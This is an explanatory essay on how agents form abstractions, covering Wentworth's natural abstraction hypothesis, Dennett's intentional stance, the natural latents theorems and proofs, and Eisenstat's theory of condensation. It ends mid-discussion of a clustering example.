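# How agents form abstractions and whether goal-directedness emerges in complex systems

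## Abstraction, goal-directedness and the terms needed to discuss them

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what matters for some range of predictions or decisions. The temperature of a gas is one example. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, describes a sealed box of fluid, a few centimetres across, at two levels. The box holds about 10²⁴ atoms, so a full atomic description takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. At the level of fluids, a few smooth functions that give the density, pressure and temperature at each point are enough. If the fluid is a gas that has settled down, those functions are constant across the box, and an engineer can work out from two or three numbers whether the lid will hold.

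Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its tendency to bring about some outcome even when circumstances change. An agent is a system that senses and acts, and whose behaviour people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gave the bacterium *E. coli* as a simple case. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*, the bacteria all converge on it.

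No agent can track 10²⁴ atoms, so every agent works with summaries. Which summaries will different agents form, and why? When does a system of many simple parts start to behave as if it pursued goals, or even become organised around them?

The two questions are connected because goals are about things an agent has concepts of. Wentworth pointed out that people care about trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. A machine with no concept of a tree cannot have the goal of protecting trees, and an engineer who wants to give it that goal has to know what inside the machine corresponds to a tree. The questions are also connected because "agent" is itself an abstraction. There is no boundary in the laws of physics between a bacterium and the water around it. Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information and makes decisions, but their models are simple dynamical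 systems with a few feedback loops, and Wentworth complained that nobody knows how to work out the goal from such a model.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Chaos is the usual explanation for why agents describe a gas by its temperature rather than by something else they could compute from its 10²⁴ atoms. If the atoms are modeled as balls that bounce around a box without losing energy, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box never change. But any small uncertainty about their exact positions and velocities grows until that information is useless for prediction. Any agent that wants to predict the gas a minute from now, whatever the agent is made of, therefore has only the unchanging quantities to go on.

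Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, generalises from cases like this one. A gear consists of a huge number of rattling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all that the rest of the gearbox responds to. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled (the phase of the moon, curses on the hill), and controlling a dozen or so makes the speed repeatable. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many kinds of mind in the same world will learn roughly the same abstractions, including those humans use. It breaks into three claims:

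- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system carries all the information that matters far away from it.
- A wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- Those summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language.

"Far away" here means on the other side of many noisy intermediate steps, which need not be a matter of metres.

The argument from chaos supports the claim about short summaries, at least for gases. It gives much weaker support to the claim that minds converge, because a world can have many good summaries, and different creatures can need different ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Both summaries are accurate, but neither animal has much use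 for the other's. Even if most other minds converged on the same concepts, human concepts could still differ from them.

Wentworth's favourite evidence for convergence is how babies learn words. A million-bit image has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need a label for practically every one. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. That seems right, but babies have nearly identical brains, and the short list could come as much from shared biology as from the structure of the world. Neural networks are a better test of whether other kinds of mind converge, although most of them learn from text and photographs that humans made.

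### Same predictions, different insides

The hypothesis is about what happens inside minds, and good predictions do not settle that. An example with two bent coins shows why. Coin A lands heads nine times in ten, and coin B one time in ten. Someone picks one of them at random, without revealing which, and flips it twice.

The flips are observables, meaning variables that both agents under discussion can measure or agree on. The identity of the coin is a latent variable, or latent, which an agent does not observe directly but includes in its model to explain how the observables are related. Before the first flip, the chance of heads is 0.5. After one head, the chance of a second rises to 0.82, because the first head is evidence for coin A. Someone who already knows that the coin is A learns nothing from the first flip and puts the chance of heads on the second at 0.9, whatever the first flip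 shows. The two flips are conditionally independent given the latent, meaning that they carry information about each other only when the latent is unknown. The chance of two heads with coin A is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. The coin's identity starts with an entropy of 1 bit, the same as any fifty-fifty question. After one flip the odds are nine to one, and about 0.47 bits remain. That remainder is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), where Y is the coin's identity and X is the result of the flip.

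Suppose a second observer has never thought about hidden coins, and expects the first flip to be fair and the second to repeat it 82% of the time. Both observers give two heads a probability of 0.41, two tails 0.41, and each mixed result 0.09. Bets on the two flips therefore couldn't distinguish the observers, even though only the first observer's model has a latent for the coin. A third flip would distinguish these particular models, but the second observer could then revise the rule without adding a coin to it.

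The philosopher W. V. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous with the case of two linguists whose manuals for translating an unknown language both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet disagree about what the sentences mean. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats this as a problem that any theory of shared concepts must overcome. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave the extreme example of a system that could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and act optimally even though everything in between looks like noise. If minds do end up with the same concepts, something besides accuracy must be responsible. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that it was robustness, since a strategy that still works when the data shift a little is more likely to rely on stable features of the world. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (Wentworth, 2025) adds communication, because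 most words are useless unless speaker and listener attach roughly matching concepts to them. Wentworth and Lorell propose a condition on single latents and call those that meet it natural latents. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Goals raise a similar difficulty, because people ascribe them based on behaviour. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

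Dennett describes three stances for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through every circuit until a move comes out. This would work in principle, and it is the only stance from which one can predict a breakdown, but it would take an absurd amount of work. From the design stance, one ignores the hardware and follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, one ignores the program as well. One ascribes to the machine a goal (checkmate), constraints (the rules) and information (where the pieces are, and perhaps that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead), then works out the most rational move. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the code, and a player's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational opponent.

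Predictions from the more convenient stances can fail in more ways. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. The intentional stance still works well enough, and people constantly use it on animals. For example, they predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

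Dennett did not think it mattered much whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Calling them information stores and goal specifications doesn't change the predictions. On this definition, something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of someone trying to predict it, which makes it sound as if goals exist only in the observer's mind.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

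*Real Patterns* is Dennett's answer to that worry. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few strays, sending that rule and a list of the strays takes far fewer bits. If there are too many strays, the list is so long that nothing is saved. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real when some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one. Whether such a description exists is a fact about the data, regardless of whether anyone ever finds it.

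The argument's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off, and at every tick each cell follows the same rule, based on its eight neighbours. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Cells only switch on and off, but a five-cell shape called a glider reappears one step along the diagonal every four ticks. Anyone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where it will be much later without computing any cells. Larger shapes called eaters destroy gliders. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer from such parts and run a chess program on it.

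The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself. An observer could predict what it will do by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is risky, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less calculation, and that advantage does not depend on the observer's taste. Dennett holds that beliefs and goals are real in this sense. Wallace applies the same test within physics and calls it "Dennett's Criterion", by which a higher-level object is real if theories that include it explain and predict well enough. Both the fluid in the box and the chess player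 on the grid meet this criterion.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also appears, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies with two sets of pictures of rough black bars. A program made one set by printing sharp bars and adding noise. The other set began as blurry clumps of dots, which a simple contrast enhancer sharpened into something like bars. "Bars plus noise" describes both sets well, although only the first process started with sharp bars. This refutes the claim that every useful pattern needs a matching structure behind it, but leaves open whether a given system has one.

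Dennett also allows that two observers can each predict a woman's behavior well for years, dismiss their misses as noise, and still disagree about whether she will kill herself. Many readers will find it hard to accept his view that there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs and desires was really hers. This is a practical problem for an engineer with a new machine. If two goals fit the machine's past behavior equally well but would lead it to act differently in a new situation, the engineer can't use that behavior to choose between them.

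### Three things that go by the name of goal-directedness

Some behaviour merely looks purposeful. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, with a grain of sand carried by the current. The two can trace similar paths, but only the larva adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change.

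A stronger claim is that ascribing a goal is the best way to predict the system. An agent's policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history or situation. *E. coli* has a simple policy. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. To use invented numbers, if it tumbles with probability 0.1 per step on the way up and 0.5 on the way down, its average run lasts ten steps towards the sugar and two steps away from it, so it drifts towards the sugar. Those two probabilities are enough to predict the next step, without ascribing a goal. But if the sugar is moved and we want to predict where the bacteria will be in an hour, ascribing the goal of reaching sugar lets us answer "near the sugar" without simulating many steps. How much an ascribed goal helps therefore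 depends on the question as well as the system.

The most demanding claim is that the system contains a mechanism that represents a goal and plans for it. Wentworth describes how *E. coli* keeps track of sugar through phosphate groups on a molecule at its surface, but he describes no mechanism that compares possible futures. A typical chess program compares them by generating moves, following their consequences and scoring the resulting positions. A programmer can find the code that scores checkmate and reverse the sign of the score, and the same search procedure will then look for ways to lose. Chai and Railton treat representation, goal-directedness and planning as separate capacities, which a system can have to different degrees.

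Predictive success does not establish that such a mechanism exists. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises a thought experiment by Dennett in which Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design that produces the same behaviour. One set of beliefs and desires predicts all three equally well, so we cannot use it to determine how Sally works. Such a mechanism can also exist when these predictions fail. A chess program can represent checkmate, plan for it, and still play so badly that an opponent who expects rational moves will predict almost none of them.

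## Temperature in a gas: when two agents must share a concept

The two observers of the bent coins made the same bets, but only one of them had a concept of a hidden coin. If every good predictor of a gas still ends up with a concept of temperature, something about gases must cause this. Wentworth first looked for the cause in what happens to information as it travels.

### Information that survives at a distance

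Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* treats the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player passes it on wrongly one time in a hundred. The hundredth player has it right about 57% of the time, and the five-hundredth does almost no better than chance. But any part of a message that every player passes on correctly arrives intact, however long the line is. In a kitchen, the players are the successive layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer. The toaster affects later layers only through earlier ones, so the information a layer carries about the toaster can't increase from one layer to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. According to the theorem, in the limit of long distances, quantities that pass from layer to layer without error carry all the remaining information.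 In a sealed box of gas, where the layers are successive moments, total energy is such a quantity.

One reader's deliberately uncharitable summary was that half of the telephone theorem is a tautology and the other half says only that you cannot keep losing information forever. The theorem also falls short of what Wentworth wanted to use it for. Information may approach its final level slowly, so that no quantity is exactly conserved at any finite distance. And the theorem follows one chain from one fixed end, while a useful summary of a nearby object has to serve predictions about many different distant things. Wentworth (2023), in *The Lightcone Theorem*, describes the telephone theorem as the main foundation of his work on abstraction for about a year and a half. But the telephone theorem does not include a second agent, so it could not show that two minds will share a concept.

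### Alice, Bob and two chunks of gas

Wentworth and Lorell's version of the problem has two agents and doesn't rely on long distances. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, which includes two observables, X₁ and X₂. For the gas, let X₁ be the positions and velocities of all the atoms in a chunk at one end of the box, and X₂ the same for a chunk at the other end. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but their models may use completely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

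The answer uses two conditions on a latent:

- **Mediation.** A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M. Written out, P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) × P(x₂ | m) for all values.
- **Redundancy.** A latent R is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either one alone determines it. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A natural latent must both mediate between variables and be redundant over them. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because the rolls are independent once the bias is known. A bicycle's colour in a photograph is redundant over small patches of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour.

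Redundancy is an old idea in information theory, where a variable that is a function of each of several others is called a "common part". *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) uses the fact that there is always a largest common part, which is unique up to relabelling and determines every other common part. So any two chunks of the world have a best candidate for a natural latent, though it may be trivial or fail to mediate.

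Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know M. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂).

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ both contain R, and anything they have in common must go through M. The exact version has a short proof. Fix a value m of the mediator, and let p be the probability, given m, that R has some particular value r.

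1. Since R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the probability that f₁(X₁) equals r is p, and so is the probability that f₂(X₂) equals r.
2. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. The probability that both equal r is therefore p × p.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always have the same value, so the probability that both equal r is just p.
4. Hence p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.

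Given m, then, every value of R is either impossible or certain. Only one value can be certain, so anyone who knows M also knows R.

The approximate version is H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂, where ε_med is the mediation error of M, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors of R. H(R|M) is the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known. Learning X₁ as well would leave at most ε₁ of it. The rest is information that X₁ shares with R given M. X₂ determines R to within ε₂ bits, so given M, X₁ shares at most ε₂ more bits with R than with X₂. X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits given M.

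If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. The two latents can differ only in how their values are labeled, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. By the same argument, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent.

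### What Alice can be sure of translating

Wentworth and Lorell require only that Bob's latent mediates, meaning that it fully explains why the two chunks are related. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem applies with Bob's latent as M, so hers is a function of his even if his isn't natural.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and she wants it to be a function of every mediating latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is known. His only concept would then be a complete list of the atoms at one end of the box, which is impractical but allowed. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only ones Alice can be sure of translating if she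 knows nothing more about Bob.

This guarantee is weaker than the word "share" suggests. It runs in one direction, so Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. The function that recovers Alice's latent from Bob's may also be very hard to compute, so Bob might hold the temperature only in the way that an encrypted file holds its text. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect a more explicit representation. A system that has to predict one chunk from another through a narrow channel would do well to send the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with losing individual inputs would do well to track what many inputs have in common. Both reasons point to natural latents, but they are informal arguments about the pressures on a mind and don't prove anything about its internal structure.

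Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a physicist who wants a concept to still hold after the current theory is replaced could check whether it is a natural latent over things the theory predicts correctly. If it is, any later theory that makes the same predictions, and whose own latents explain how those things are related, will determine the old concept, just as general relativity contains Newtonian gravity as a limit.

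### When natural latents exist

If two strings of ten random bits always have the same first five bits, and the remaining bits are independent, then the five shared bits are an exact natural latent. You can read them off either string, and the strings are independent once you know them. In every exact case, you can likewise read the same quantity off either observable, and the two observables are independent once you know its value.

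If noise lets every value of X₁ occur with every value of X₂, however rarely, then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds only if both functions are constant. A constant latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ only if they are already independent. Real measurements nearly always have such noise, so the natural latents of interest are approximate.

Sometimes there isn't even a good approximate one. Suppose the second of two fair coins matches the first nine times in ten, so they share 0.53 bits of information. A constant latent has no redundancy error but leaves all 0.53 bits unexplained. A latent that copies the first coin mediates perfectly, but the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. No function of the two coins has a total error below 0.47 bits. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) uses data compression to introduce Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which deals with whole sets of latents.

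### Ten flips and a thousand flips

One flip of a bent coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. The coin's identity is therefore far from redundant over two single flips, and the observer whose model had no hidden coin didn't need one. If the observables are instead two batches of ten flips each, one batch leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty, because a coin that lands heads nine times in ten hardly ever looks like one that lands tails nine times in ten. The batches are independent given the coin, so its identity is very nearly an exact natural latent. An observer who predicts both batches correctly, and has any latent that makes them independent, has information that determines which coin it was to within 0.006 bits.

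In a harder case from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is only approximately a redundant latent, because the second batch may have a different median.

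The average uncertainty about the first median, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits. As a rough check, a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That is 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is about one bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits overall. With 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04.

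A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function usually predicts one variable correctly from the other. It does, because the error rate of the best guess is never more than half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time, and someone who knew the bias of Carol's coin would guess the median incorrectly only a little over 1% of the time.

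The median is not itself a natural latent, since it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but she can't infer that from "heads won" alone. Batch size also matters. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, while 500 rolls reveal a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables before looking for a natural latent.

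### Back to temperature

No single atom determines the temperature of a gas, but at room temperature a chunk of a billion atoms of a simple gas determines it to within about a hundredth of a degree. A distant chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature. Because of chaos, the details of the two chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore both redundant and a mediator.

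Temperature has infinitely many digits, and no finite chunk of the gas determines them all. Carol's coin has the same problem. If Alice rounds the temperature to the nearest degree, either chunk gives her the rounded value with an error of about 0.02 bits (the redundancy error). But both chunks also carry information about the next digits, so they share more than four bits that the rounded temperature doesn't explain (the mediation error). Rounding more finely lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy error.

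Alice's side of the guarantee still holds, because it needs only a small redundancy error from her and a small mediation error from Bob. Whatever Bob uses to explain the resemblance between the chunks gives the temperature to the nearest degree, with at most about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. Alice can't assume that her rounded temperature gives her everything Bob uses, because he may have a finer thermometer.

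### Noisy latents, and a proof that took a year to repair

Wentworth and Lorell used to work with a looser notion, the stochastic natural latent, which keeps mediation but weakens redundancy. Once you know X₁, you must learn nothing new about the latent from X₂, and vice versa. Temperature together with the result of an unrelated coin toss qualifies, because neither chunk contains any information about the toss. It would fail the strict, or deterministic, conditions because you can't determine the toss from either chunk.

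Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, since you only need to look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but they come with a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee Alice only a stochastic function of Bob's latent, which is a noisy translation. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a constant factor, and they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. The proof is easy when the error is zero, because you can discard the noise, but it turned out to be very hard when there are small errors.

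In August 2025 they published a proof of their own, with a constant of 9. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve that constant but after about 20 hours found a fatal flaw in the proof, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step replaced the latent with a resampled copy and used an approximation to limit the resulting error. The approximation works only when the two distributions involved are close. They aren't close when the distributions are very lopsided, and with Lorell's help Harwood and Gillen found cases in which the resulting error exceeds any fixed multiple of the original error.

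The flaw invalidated the proof but left the conjecture open. When Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for a counterexample, the worst case they found for two-valued variables had a deterministic error about 1.82 times the stochastic one, and three-valued variables did no worse. They also tried to prove the conjecture using three crude latents that are always available: a constant and a copy of each observable. The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these three. A reader showed that this approach fails for the half-matching strings, which have an exact natural latent even though each of the three crude latents has an error of five bits (for strings of length ten).

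Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it was too ugly. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1771 times that of the best stochastic one. Contributors then used AI models to cut the constant to 698 and later to 96. Another reader, mainly with the help of GPT-5.6, extended the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number. For two observables, the constant can't go below about 1.948, slightly above what earlier searches had suggested. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits, which is usable, but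 an error of 0.05 bits gives a bound of 4.8 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

Lorell's theorem has another limitation besides the size of its constant. One reader had hoped for a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy error may grow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample using the two coins that match nine times in ten. The stochastic latent reveals the first coin one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It leaves 0.526 bits unexplained, and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant latent leaves 0.531 bits unexplained, so it mediates slightly worse than the stochastic latent and fails the stricter condition. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic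 latent reveals the coin less often. The counterexample doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because the theorem adds the errors together, and the constant latent's total is almost as low as the stochastic latent's.

None of this affects the theorems about Alice and Bob, which use the deterministic conditions from the start. But because of the result, someone who finds a good enough stochastic latent in a dataset knows that a deterministic one also exists and can look for it.

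### The criticisms of 2023

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) organised Wentworth's claims and formally proved several of them, including the telephone theorem. They also criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They noted that several key claims had no theorem behind them, that the results did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions, and that the project had gone almost two years without a major empirical test, although it aimed to test a hypothesis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, was harsher the same year. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions but found the technical ideas oversold, and underwhelming when examined closely.

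The later theorems address part of this. They hold at finite distances, quantify every error, and derive agreement between two agents from explicit assumptions, whereas the telephone theorem did not include agents.

The theorems do not support the claim that abstractions are small. Wentworth conceded to Chan and colleagues that he had treated conserved quantities as necessarily few, based on examples from physics, and that this is not true in general. For example, two strings of two million bits each whose first halves match have a natural latent a million bits long. The complaint about encoding also stands, since the theorems show only that one latent is a function of another. Whether real minds have such latents is an empirical question, and trained neural networks are the obvious source of evidence.

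Soares's verdict is harder to settle with a theorem. The proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent takes four lines, and nearly all the substance is in the choice of conditions, so the result's value depends on how often two minds meet those conditions.

### Agreement on predictions

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. This condition can fail when one of them knows more. Suppose Bob has read a thermometer and knows that the gas is at exactly 300 kelvin. The two chunks are then independent for him, and he needs no latent to explain why they are alike. Alice hasn't seen the thermometer, so she does need one. The theorem doesn't apply because their probabilities differ.

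A creature from a place where the temperature never changed would always be in Bob's position. It could predict its surroundings well without ever forming the concept of temperature. Two minds in the same world can therefore end up with different natural latents if they have met different parts of it. An AI system that predicts much better than people poses a related problem, because its probabilities can match human ones only where people already predict about as well as possible. People may predict that well for warm rooms, but probably not for economies.

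### Agreement on how to divide the world

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Suppose Alice divides an ideal gas into its left and right halves, while Bob divides it into the positions and the velocities of all the atoms. Both divisions cover the whole gas. Alice finds temperature but Bob doesn't, because the atoms of an ideal gas are spread evenly through the box whether it is hot or cold. Positions therefore carry no information about temperature, so it isn't redundant over Bob's observables. The positions and velocities are also independent, so there is no correlation for a latent to explain.

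Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on some way to break the world up. They usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, which seems reasonable for creatures with bodies. But this assumption already includes some of the convergence that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that abstractions depend on the observer as well as the world, which is compatible with the theorems. Dennett's insect-eating bird and anteater perceive the same ants through different observables, so the theorems don't require them to share a concept.

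Bob's latent also has to account for everything that links the two observables. Each bit of the link that his model leaves unexplained weakens the guarantee by one bit. The temperature of a gas in whole degrees carries perhaps eight or nine bits, so Bob's model could be fairly inaccurate and his latent would still hold most of that information. A yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, so a one-bit error in Bob's model would leave Alice with no guarantee that he has the concept at all.

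## Organising data by the questions it answers: the theory of condensation

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems deal with one latent at a time, but a mind has thousands of concepts, many of which overlap. The same object can be a plant, a tree and an oak. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of latents. Its main result is that two agents who organise the same data well enough, by a particular standard, will organise it into roughly the same concepts.

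### What compression leaves out

Claude Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data. Codes that get close to this limit are often useless for looking anything up. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, gives the example of a weather record. If sun, cloud and rain are equally common, each day carries about 1.58 bits. That isn't a whole number, so the shortest codes have to mix information about several days within single bits. No part of the file holds only Tuesday's weather, so to find out whether it rained on Tuesday you have to decompress the other days as well.

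In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory, Demski imagines an information desk. Guests bring questions from a fixed list, often several at once. The clerks have a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. Once a guest has finished asking, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only goal is to minimise the total amount of text the clerk fetches. Shelf space and the work of deriving answers from the notebooks don't count.

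Suppose that fluid mechanics takes 60 pages, population dynamics takes 50, and the differential equations that both rely on take 40. The library could hold one book, two self-contained books, or three notebooks, with the one on differential equations tagged for both subjects.

| Pages fetched for a question about | One book | Two books | Three notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 150 | 100 | 100 |
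| Population dynamics | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 150 | 190 | 150 |

The single book is as short as possible overall, but every guest has to wait for all of it. The two self-contained books repeat the equations. Only the three notebooks give every guest the shortest possible wait, and they are also the only arrangement that puts differential equations in their own notebook.

### The simple score and the conditioned score

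The formal version replaces the questions with random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables, or givens, and replaces the notebooks with latents. Each latent is labelled by the set S of givens it contributes to, so Y₁₂ is the information relevant to X₁ and X₂ and to no other given. Most of the possible latents are usually empty. The one firm rule is that the latents that contribute to a given must together determine it.

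Let A be a set of givens that someone asks about. The simple score of A is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to anything in A. This overstates the cost, because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always has the one on differential equations as well, so the first can be shorter by relying on the second. The conditioned score allows for this:

score(A) = the sum of H(Y_S | Y_above S), over every S that overlaps A,

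where "above S" means all the latents that contribute to everything in S and to something else besides. Neither score can be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the answers, because the clerk has to be able to reconstruct the answers from what is on the desk.

*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) splits the excess into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

score(A) − H(X_A) = R + D.

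R is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains once you know the answers. It is positive if the clerk has fetched something that the answers don't determine. D measures how much the latents depend on each other beyond what the latents above them explain. It is positive if, for example, two notebooks repeat the same material.

### When every question costs the minimum

A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of givens. By Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper, this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

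- Every latent is a function of any single given that it contributes to.
- Each latent is independent of the latents that are neither above nor below it, once you know those above it.

The bent coins fail the first condition. If the givens are flips of one coin, and the coin's identity is a latent that contributes to all of them, a question about one flip requires 1 bit for the identity and 0.47 bits for the flip, although the flip's entropy is only 1 bit. The extra 0.47 bits are the uncertainty about the coin that remains after one flip. A question about ten flips requires 5.69 bits, only 0.003 more than their joint entropy, whereas storing the ten flips separately would take 10 bits.

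Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same givens. By Theorem 5.15, for any set S, Alice's latent for S and all her latents above it together determine Bob's latent for S and all his latents above it, and vice versa. To see why, take one of Alice's latents that contributes only to X₁ and X₂.

1. Her latent is a function of X₁ alone, and also of X₂ alone.
2. Bob's latents for X₁ determine X₁, so they determine her latent. His latents for X₂ do too.
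3. These two piles of Bob's latents are independent once you know the latents that are in both.
4. If two independent piles both determine the same thing, the latents common to both must already determine it. This is the p = p² argument again.

The latents in both piles are those that contribute to both X₁ and X₂, as the theorem states. For larger sets, the same argument works with more piles. As with natural latents, Alice needs latents that she can determine from the data, and Bob needs latents that explain why the parts of the data are related.

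The theorem matches each latent only when it is taken together with those above it, because reading one notebook can require another. Alice might write her notes on fluid mechanics plainly, while Bob inverts every bit of his if the first bit of his notebook on differential equations is a 1. Bob's notes on fluid mechanics are then ambiguous on their own but clear when read with his notebook on differential equations, and his scores are as good as hers.

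### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Gillen and Chiang (2026) work through a less tidy case in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. The data are 36 points on a plane that always form four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with the centres in each group fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Gillen and Chiang compare three models that could predict these points equally well.

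The first model generates the points in sequence, and each point depends on all the earlier ones. Answering a question about the first point requires information equal to exactly that point's entropy, so the score there is perfect. But a question about the last point requires all the earlier points too, and most other sets of points score badly for the same reason. The second model samples one random vector and passes it through a neural network that outputs all 36 points, as many image generators do. Every question then requires the whole vector, so only the question about all the points at once scores well.

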